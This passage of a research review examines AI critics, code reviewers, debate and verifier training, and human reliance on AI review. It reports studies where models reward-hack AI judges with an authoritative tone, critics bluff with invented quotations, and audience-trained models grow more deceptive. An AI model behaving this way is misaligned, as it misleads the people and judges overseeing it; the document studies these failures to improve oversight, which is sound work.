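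Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used this relationship to study 29 models on three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Some of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. One of these, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, fixed 48% of its wrong answers to school maths problems and spoiled 4% of its right ones, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. Another, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed 27% and spoiled only 2.5%, but its accuracy fell slightly because more than nine in ten of its first answers were already right. A length limit often cut its working short, so it may do better with a higher limit.

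Reasoning models can also correct themselves before they give a first answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers inserted errors into a model's working. A small Qwen model openly corrected 82% of the errors on one set of maths problems and 43% on another. On the second set, models from the R1 family almost never corrected the errors openly, but their final answers were still right in 55% to 78% of cases. The title of the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues is therefore too pessimistic for current models. But silent correction is no use in a critic, because the proposer's draft stays wrong if the critic doesn't mention the error.

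Outside feedback still makes a large difference. Rahman and colleagues found that agents went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and test results steered them back. Computer-use agents got less of this feedback and were more likely to notice a mistake but remain stuck.

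### OpenAI's test of a cheaper reviewer

Checking an answer can take less computation than producing one. OpenAI tested this with Codex, its coding system, which uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) took code containing bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and had a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, examine it with different limits on how much it could reason.

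The reviewer found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the proposer used to write the code. More reasoning by the reviewer mostly reduced false alarms. This makes sense if a model has to explore many possibilities to write a change, while a reviewer can form a few suspicions about the finished code and test each one.

At every budget, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in code that Codex had written than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. One possible reason is that a model tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Another is that Codex had already removed the obvious bugs, leaving harder ones. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two sets of code contained different bugs. If the experiment were repeated with a reviewer from another company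 and that reviewer also did worse on Codex's code, the first explanation would be less likely.

The test set also limits what the recall figures mean, because it contains only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs and the earlier reviewer found 40 of them. If a new reviewer finds 32 of those 40, its measured recall is 80%. If it finds only 6 of the other 60, its true recall is 38%. The actual reviewers came from the same company and probably have similar strengths, so the measured recall is likely to be too high.

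The test set could instead hide a reviewer's improvement. If more reasoning lets the reviewer find ten new bugs that aren't on the list, its recall won't change. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people would need to check any new findings. The experiment is good evidence that a review with less reasoning can find many of the bugs that one with more reasoning finds, but weaker evidence about how many bugs it misses.

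### If both roles improve together

When the same model serves as proposer and critic, improving the model improves both. For a problem like factoring, the critic keeps its advantage because one multiplication confirms the factors, however the proposer found them. Most code and reports have no such simple check, so the critic's advantage depends on the models as well as the task, and it could shrink as the models improve.

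As proposers improve, they probably first stop making the mistakes that are easiest to catch. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and proposes that the stronger model's errors were "deeper". Three models are too few to establish a trend. Earlier results from Saunders and colleagues were more hopeful. Their larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but the same models' ability to criticise improved even faster.

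Training can also use up this advantage. If a developer trains a model to give answers that the same model, acting as a critic, would accept, the model will make fewer of the errors it can detect. A larger share of its remaining errors will then be ones it can't detect. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes theoretical work in which repeated self-improvement closes the gap between a model's ability to produce answers and its ability to check them.

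Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, which used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Training a small Gemma model on its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 31% to at most 45% before the gains levelled off, while training it on the true answers raised it to 53%. When a larger Gemma model could revise its solutions in response to criticism, it did nearly as well with its own verdicts as with the true answers. The smallest model gained almost nothing, probably because its verdicts were too unreliable to learn from. A critic's advantage may therefore grow with capability at first, even if training later uses it up.

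In some work, checking is already the bottleneck. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a test of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The pool contained a correct attempt for 98.9% of the tasks. When a model had to pick the best attempt without knowing which were correct, the success rate was 86.5%. Poor checking may not explain the whole gap, since the full pool probably contained more attempts than the model had to choose from. But having the same model repeat each evaluation 16 times helped only a little, raising its accuracy at comparing pairs of attempts from 74.7% to 77.4%.

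OpenAI checks whether its code reviewer's advantage is shrinking by comparing how often it raises useful issues in Codex-written and human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both, though they say no direct measurement of the advantage exists. Their comparison counts only the reviewer's comments, so it leaves out any bug that a new model both writes and misses. A more informative measure would count, for each new model, the bugs that tests or users later found in code that passed its review.

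## False alarms, missed errors and the people who act on reviews

As a proposer improves, a larger share of its critic's reports can be false alarms, even if the critic is as good as before. The proposer makes fewer errors for the critic to find, but the critic still reads just as much sound work and wrongly flags some of it.

A hypothetical critic reviews 1,000 changes to a program, 100 of which contain a serious bug. It catches 70% of the buggy changes and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It therefore raises 70 correct flags and 45 false alarms, so about 61% of its flags are right. A year later, better coding models have cut the number of buggy changes to 10 in 1,000. The critic still catches 70% of buggy changes and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, but it now raises 7 correct flags and about 50 false alarms, so only about 12% of its flags are right.

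The critic's recall is 70% in both years, but an engineer who reads its flags would think it had become much worse. The changes it passes have become safer. In the first year, 30 of those 885 changes (3.4%) contain a serious bug, compared with 3 of about 943 (0.3%) in the second. Most of this improvement comes from the better code, since even an unreviewed change now has only a 1% chance of containing a serious bug.

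The team could tell the critic to report only bugs it is nearly sure of. If it then catches only 50% of buggy changes and flags only 1% of sound ones, it makes 5 correct flags and about 10 false alarms in the second year. A third of its flags are now right, but it misses two more bugs than before.

### What a comment is worth

Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's code reviewer, use a rule to decide whether that is a good exchange. The value of a comment is

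P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A review comment that catches a bug prevents the harm the bug would have done if it had gone unnoticed. Somebody has to spend time checking each comment, whether it is right or wrong. A false alarm can do further damage, for example if an engineer believes it and changes code that worked.

Suppose an escaped bug costs $600, checking a flag takes an engineer half an hour and costs $60, and a false alarm does another $100 of damage on average. The average flag is then worth $266 in the first year but loses $73 in the second, although the critic hasn't changed.

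| Buggy changes in 1,000 | Setting | Correct flags | False alarms | Flags that are right | Value of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sensitive | 70 | 45 | 61% | $30,600 |
| 100 | Cautious | 50 | 9 | 85% | $25,600 |
| 10 | Sensitive | 7 | about 50 | 12% | −$4,100 |
| 10 | Cautious | 5 | about 10 | 34% | $1,100 |

The sensitive setting is better when bugs are common, and the cautious one when they are rare. With these costs, a flag is worth raising if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. That threshold depends heavily on what a bug costs. If an escaped bug costs $3,000, even flags that are right only 12% of the time are worth $224 each. A team should therefore accept many more false alarms in its billing code than in a settings menu. Teams can adjust for this in OpenAI's reviewer by writing instructions for a whole project or one part of it.

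A correct comment can also be worse than no comment. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

The rule scores only the comments a critic makes, so it can't be the only measure of a critic. A critic that never comments misses every bug, but it scores zero, which is higher than the sensitive critic's score in the second year.

It is also hard to predict how long a comment will take to check. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described deciding that a comment was wrong, then finding after an hour's work that it was right. Someone who gave up after ten minutes would have recorded a false alarm. OpenAI hired experienced engineers to grade the reviewer's comments, and they too found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Measured precision therefore depends partly on how patient the graders are and how well they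 know the code.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI had faced the same trade-off with an earlier critic. Contractors rated ChatGPT's answers as part of its training, but its mistakes were becoming too subtle for them to catch reliably. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

To produce the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They were also supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Already knowing about one serious bug made the ranking easier. McAleese and colleagues trained a scoring model on these rankings and used it to train the critic.

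"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find, but because people invented them, they may not resemble the mistakes models make. The natural bugs came from answers in which an earlier contractor had already spotted a problem, so the test left out bugs that people tend to miss.

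Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), this was partly because CriticGPT made fewer trivial complaints and invented fewer problems. Contractors also preferred its critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about fifty minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments than the models did and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

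Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this with a search procedure:

1. The critic has to quote a passage of the code and comment on it, and it does so in four different ways.
2. The scoring model picks the best two versions.
3. The critic extends each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four ways, and the process continues for four rounds.
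4. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, the program picks the one with the highest total of its score and a bonus for each passage quoted.

A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The researchers could change this balance by adjusting the bonus, without retraining the critic. They didn't know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole process at each setting.

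Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time. The assisted critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's but more than those of unaided contractors. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

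CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When other contractors saw its critique, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of critiques if the answers CriticGPT faulted were already worse than average. Convincing but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made mistakes after seeing invented problems.

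In another test, contractors had twenty minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. An early critic did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, and the researchers suspect that a single critique used too little computation to find the bugs in the incorrect solutions.

### The reviewer OpenAI deployed

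CriticGPT read short pieces of code in isolation, while the Codex reviewer can open the rest of the project and run code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, it found more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. A stricter instruction can only trade one kind of mistake for the other, but more information can reduce both. For example, a change that makes a function return a refund in cents instead of dollars looks harmless until the reviewer opens the code that handles the payment. The reviewer might also find that a seemingly missing check is in another file. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further.

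By October 2025 the system was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, and it reviews every pull request in the company's own repositories. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The lower rate may mean that more of the comments on Codex's code were wrong, or that people are less willing to work on code they didn't write, but we can't tell which from these percentages.

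### Checking during training

OpenAI tuned this reviewer to put precision before recall, but it does the opposite with the automated checks it uses while training models to write code. No engineer spends time reading complaints from these checks, and a false alarm lowers one score among a great many, which usually does little harm. If a false alarm in training costs the equivalent of $10 and the other figures stay the same, a complaint with only a 2% chance of being right is worth making.

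A missed bug is worse in training than in a deployed reviewer, because the model being trained gets a good score for buggy code and becomes more likely to write similar code for every customer. The training-time checker can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer wanted.

False alarms in training do little harm only if they follow no pattern. If a checker always objects when a function lacks a certain safety check, even where the check is pointless, the model will learn to add it everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive checker may write overly cautious code that annoys its users. A deployed reviewer with the same sensitivity would produce so many comments that engineers would stop reading them. OpenAI therefore treats training the deployed reviewer as a separate task. CriticGPT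 was an intermediate case because it assisted training, but people had to read its critiques.

### Bugs that nobody reported

The share of comments that authors act on doesn't measure how many bugs a reviewer misses. Of every 100 pull requests that Codex wrote, 64 received no comment. Those 64 might contain one serious bug or twenty, and the share of comments acted on would still be 46%. If a reviewer commented only on the most obvious bugs, authors would probably act on a larger share of its comments, but it would miss more bugs.

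Acting on a comment does not prove that it was right. A developer interviewed for *Level Up!*, by Newman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, described AI comments that sounded plausible but made no sense, and said people had introduced problems by changing their code to follow them. Developers also decline comments for many reasons. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), an industrial study, reports that developers closed 26.2% of an AI tool's comments without acting on them. Some of these comments were wrong, and others concerned code outside the task.

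Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need a later bug fix. This comes closer to measuring missed errors, but they give no figures, and the drop could also be due to better code.

To measure misses directly, researchers need bugs that somebody found independently of the reviewer. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each with one known bug. Human reviewers had pointed out half of the bugs before the merge. The other half had escaped review and developers had fixed them later, so the researchers traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them. AI reviewers then examined each change as it was before the fix, without being told that it contained a bug.

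The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its top five comments for 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those they had missed. Its average was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a Claude model five months older. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may miss fewer bugs.

AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company than on the open-source projects. Only 23% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, so a reviewer more often needed to know the rest of the code or the purpose of the product. A company that relies on the open-source results could therefore underestimate how many bugs its own reviewer misses.

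The test doesn't measure precision, because the researchers checked only whether one of Opus 5's roughly six comments per change described the known bug. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has found, which may be the hardest to detect.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The researchers built the test so that people had caught half of the bugs before the merge. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. This calculation assumes that people would still have found all the bugs in their half if they had read the AI's review first.

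### When people trust a clean review

Trębacz says developers have begun to rely on the reviewer and may take its approval to mean that code is safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past review and doesn't consider this a major problem so far. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, a developer says people might assume that if there were any other issue, "the bot would have written it".

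In the first-year example, suppose a careful engineer working alone would catch 80 of the 100 bugs and miss 20. If the critic correctly flags 70 and the engineer stays as careful, the engineer would also catch 80% of the remaining 30, and only 6 would escape. But if clean reviews lead the engineer to skim and catch only 10% of those 30, 27 bugs escape, more than without the critic. The critic makes things worse if the engineer catches fewer than a third of the bugs it misses. This assumes that the engineer accepts every correct flag and finds the bugs the critic missed no harder to catch than the others. If the engineer and the critic tend to miss the same bugs, even a careful engineer will catch fewer than 24 of the 30.

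Many developers are aware of the risk. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at one large company in the summer of 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses. They asked some of the respondents about AI review, and 78% of those said it had improved the quality of their reviews. But 46% said that, at least half the time, they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. These figures reflect developers' impressions of their own work, so they can't show whether more bugs escaped.

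Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers review some programs without help and others starting from a review by ChatGPT. Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. The median developer found half the planted problems, with or without ChatGPT's review. Those reviews already contained 42% of the problems on average, so developers who started from one added very little.

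AI help didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 minutes with it, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Even when the researchers supplied a review that correctly listed every planted problem, developers had to read it and check each comment.

The experiment was small and used a model that is now old. Today's AI critics find a larger share of bugs, so people who only confirm their comments may do better than people working alone, but they would still miss most of what the critic misses. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after people have finished their own, which would keep the two reviews independent but wouldn't save time.

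Experience may also make people less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests on GitHub during 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient generally.

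Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their commenting most. But better code would have the same effect, since a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less. Developers updated the coding agents during the study, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality.

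*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source AI projects, where people now write fewer review comments per thousand lines of code. That too could mean less attention, but the figure would also fall if AI tools wrote longer code or dealt with small problems first. Some people, however, have become stricter. One developer told Newman et al. that changes from familiar colleagues now need as much scrutiny as an intern's, because nobody can tell how closely the author looked at them.

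### Evidence and verdicts

Better experiments exist for fact-checking, where researchers know the right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker was right more often overall (87.7%, compared with 75.1% for people). But people did better on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, so the researchers studied what kind of help people needed with those.

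Some people saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination of these. Evidence alone worked best:

| What happened | Without help | With evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong | 61.5% | 64.0% |

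The small gain in the second row could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the evidence misled people. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues also tried using the AI's verdicts where it was confident and, for all other cases, a majority vote of people shown the evidence. This reached 91.3% accuracy, higher than the AI or the people achieved alone.

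In a later round, after people from the same pool had practised, evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone. A team that tests its review tools on beginners could therefore choose a design that later makes its experts less accurate.

Other experiments support the view that people follow correct advice more than they resist wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which also studied questions where the AI was unsure, one form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. The paper treats this gap as a sign of over-reliance, but the gap alone is weak evidence of harm because the help didn't significantly lower accuracy when the AI was wrong.

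Over-reliance also does less harm when the AI is much more accurate than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether lawsuits met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement. People who used it caught most of its mistakes but accepted some, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

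In code review, a critic can support a bug report with a failing test or an input that crashes the program, much like the witnesses that Marro and colleagues require. An engineer can then check the bug without trusting the critic. A clean review comes with no such evidence. The critic could list the files it opened and the tests it ran, which would at least show an engineer where it hadn't looked, but none of these experiments tested that.

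The developers Newman and colleagues studied reported useful ways to handle most problems with AI review, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when someone has approved many AI-written changes in a row. A team could also plant a few bugs that its critic misses, count how many its engineers catch after the critic reports no problems, and remove the rest before release.

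## Competition between AI systems and the possibility of collusion

Planting bugs can show a team what its people miss, but somebody has to keep planting them. Competition between AI systems is another way to find mistakes. Developers can reward a system for giving a better answer than a rival, or for exposing the rival's errors. Whether this helps depends on what the judge can check.

### Correct answers and appealing ones

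Suppose a homeowner sends two AI systems a photo of a crack in a wall and asks whether it is dangerous. One answers that the crack is probably harmless, but that a photo isn't enough to be sure and the homeowner should measure it again in three months. The other answers that it is certainly harmless. If one in five cracks like this gets worse, the first answer is better, but the homeowner can't tell and may well choose the answer that lets them stop worrying. A homeowner who waited three months before choosing would know much better which system to trust.

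A more confident system can beat a more accurate one even when the judge can check most answers. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and a more confident one is right 60% of the time, independently. When the judge can check the answers, they pick the right one if only one system is right, and otherwise toss a coin. The more accurate system then wins 60% of the time. When the judge can't check, the confident system always wins, though real judges are less easily swayed. Under these assumptions, the more accurate system wins more often overall only if the judge can check more than 83% of the questions.

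Drexler analysed a similar problem in his 2019 report. Let *a* be the chance that a client follows a piece of advice, and *v* the benefit if they do. Suppose honest advice to a small business has a 50% chance of being followed and would bring in $1,000, while exaggerated advice has a 90% chance and would bring in $700.

| What the developer rewards | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
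| Results, *a* × *v* | $500 | $630 |
| Benefit if the client follows the advice, *v* | $1,000 | $700 |
| Demand, *a* | 50% | 90% |

Rewarding a system for results gives it a reason to manipulate the client. Drexler recommends rewarding the benefit that advice would bring if the client followed it, because manipulation doesn't increase this benefit. He also warns that developers who compete for users will tend to reward demand, much as competition for attention favours false news stories. Under his recommendation, someone must still estimate the benefit of advice, including advice that nobody followed, which the homeowner can't do.

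El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when models learn from winning over an audience. Two small open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts about news articles. An OpenAI model simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

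With that version, deceptive or otherwise harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most rates were low. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, and the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

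Models that became more deceptive did not always win more often. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading after training, but they beat the original model's pitches only slightly more than half the time. Some of the increase in deception may therefore be a side effect of further training rather than something the audience rewarded.

Even in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, competition can encourage reward hacking, which means earning higher rewards without doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. The judge was a weaker model. In a preliminary experiment, it picked one of two solutions, and only the winner earned a reward. Reward hacking began sooner than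 when the judge scored one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### How debate is supposed to help

In that contest, neither solution pointed out mistakes in the other. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems point out each other's mistakes. They take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's false statements. In the example of the crack, the cautious system could point to an older photo in which the crack is visibly narrower. The homeowner can compare the two photos without knowing how to assess a wall.

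The proposal rests on an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears from one system can settle questions whose answers have a short proof, a class called NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which includes NP and is probably much larger.

Suppose a board game lasts 40 moves, with ten choices at each move, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. There are 10⁴⁰ possible games, and a full proof would have to cover every reply the second player could make. In a debate, one system plays the supposed winning strategy, the other plays the best replies it can find, and the judge follows just that one game to see who wins. The result settles the question only if both systems play perfectly, because a player in a winning position can still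 blunder.

Finding the perfect move may also take an impractical amount of computation. In the original theory, the honest debater could use a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs far fewer steps, a number that grows only as a power of the problem's size, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

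Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was an easy case in one respect, because the debaters could reveal unrepresentative pixels but couldn't make up false ones, as debaters who use sentences can make up false claims.

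### Does debate help weaker judges?

Experiments with text have had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In early reading-comprehension tests, short debates didn't help people. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but some of that benefit may have come from the debaters fetching evidence rather than exposing bad arguments. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported more accurate judgments after training a model to debate against itself.

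In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. One copy argued for a true claim and the other for an opposing false one. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. Other people questioned a single system that argued for one of the claims, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

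The debate group's improvement was statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit. The group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be regression to the mean. It finished nine points ahead of the other group, but the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

People were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate with others, 61% of the judgments after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could therefore accept the confident judgments and examine the rest more closely, though only 28% of the judgments were that confident.

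Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. The paper's title calls these models weaker, meaning weaker than the debaters, but all three started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. In other runs, the researchers told some judges to hold a false belief about the subject. A model that still gave the false answer after the debate may have done so because it was following that instruction, rather than because the false argument convinced it.

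*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its experiments, a model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answers. A critic running on the same model could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

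In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. Without a critic, one of these judges checked the answer in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. That fell to 16% to 31% with a critic. The two conditions always held or failed together, so these five pairings can't show whether one matters more than the other.

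Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Letting the two sides answer each other changed few verdicts. On the programming problems, giving the judge a second one-sided argument instead of a critique didn't produce the same gain. A company that wants better verdicts from finished models may therefore need only an answer, one independent critique and a judge that checks it.

### Training with debate

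Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model, with more encouraging results. One Gemini model played both proposer and critic, and a smaller Gemini model judged. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted the solution, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

For comparison, the researchers trained a proposer without a critic. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. It had learned to use an authoritative tone and other tricks that persuaded the judge without improving the mathematics. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers based rewards on the true answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when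 to stop training.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues made each adjustment to the model a quarter as large, and only half of the training taught the proposer to write solutions. A proposer that learns more slowly may take longer to learn tricks. Slower learning is less likely to explain the higher peak.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words mostly solved this, but a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers impose restrictions like these.

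When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than fifty words, the critic often bluffed, even inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply then helped the judge and improved the proposer's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from replies, but their critics hadn't spent thousands of rounds learning what a particular judge would believe.

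### Rewarding a critic for keeping quiet

In this kind of debate, the critic loses whenever the judge accepts a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training, it rarely conceded, because it received almost no reward for doing so.

*Interactive Critique-Revision Training for Reliable Structured LLM Generation* (Yu, Imani and colleagues, 2026) uses different rewards. Its game has a generator (the proposer) and a verifier (the critic). The generator fills in one line of a form. The verifier either stays silent or objects with a claim, an argument and evidence. Suppose a taxpayer earned $40,000 in wages and $500 in interest, and the generator enters a total income of $40,000. A good objection would claim that the total is wrong, argue that it must include interest, and cite both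 amounts. The generator then either keeps its first answer or revises it.

The verifier earns 1 for objecting to a wrong answer or staying silent about a right one, and 0 otherwise. After an objection, the generator earns 1 if the answer it submits is right. This gives eight cases:

| First answer | Verifier | Generator | Verifier's reward | Generator's reward for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
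| Right | Silent | No choice to make | 1 | – |
| Right | Objects | Keeps it | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Objects | Revises it | 0 | 1 if the revision is also right |
| Wrong | Silent | No choice to make | 0 | – |
| Wrong | Objects | Revises it correctly | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Objects | Revises it, but it is still wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Objects | Keeps it; the revision was also wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Objects | Keeps it; the revision was right | 1 | 0 |

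If the chance that an answer is wrong is *q*, objecting earns the verifier *q* on average and silence earns 1 − *q*. It therefore does best by objecting when an error is more likely than not. A developer who considers missed errors worse than needless objections can weight them differently. If a miss costs *m* and a needless objection costs *f*, the verifier should object when

*q* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

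If misses are penalized four times as heavily as false objections, the verifier should object whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. This training gives it no incentive to object to everything or to nothing.

Yu and colleagues tested the game on American tax forms with two small Qwen models. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41% to 53% and the larger model's from 53% to 57%. The best methods that trained only a generator reached 52% and 55%, so the game added just one or two points.

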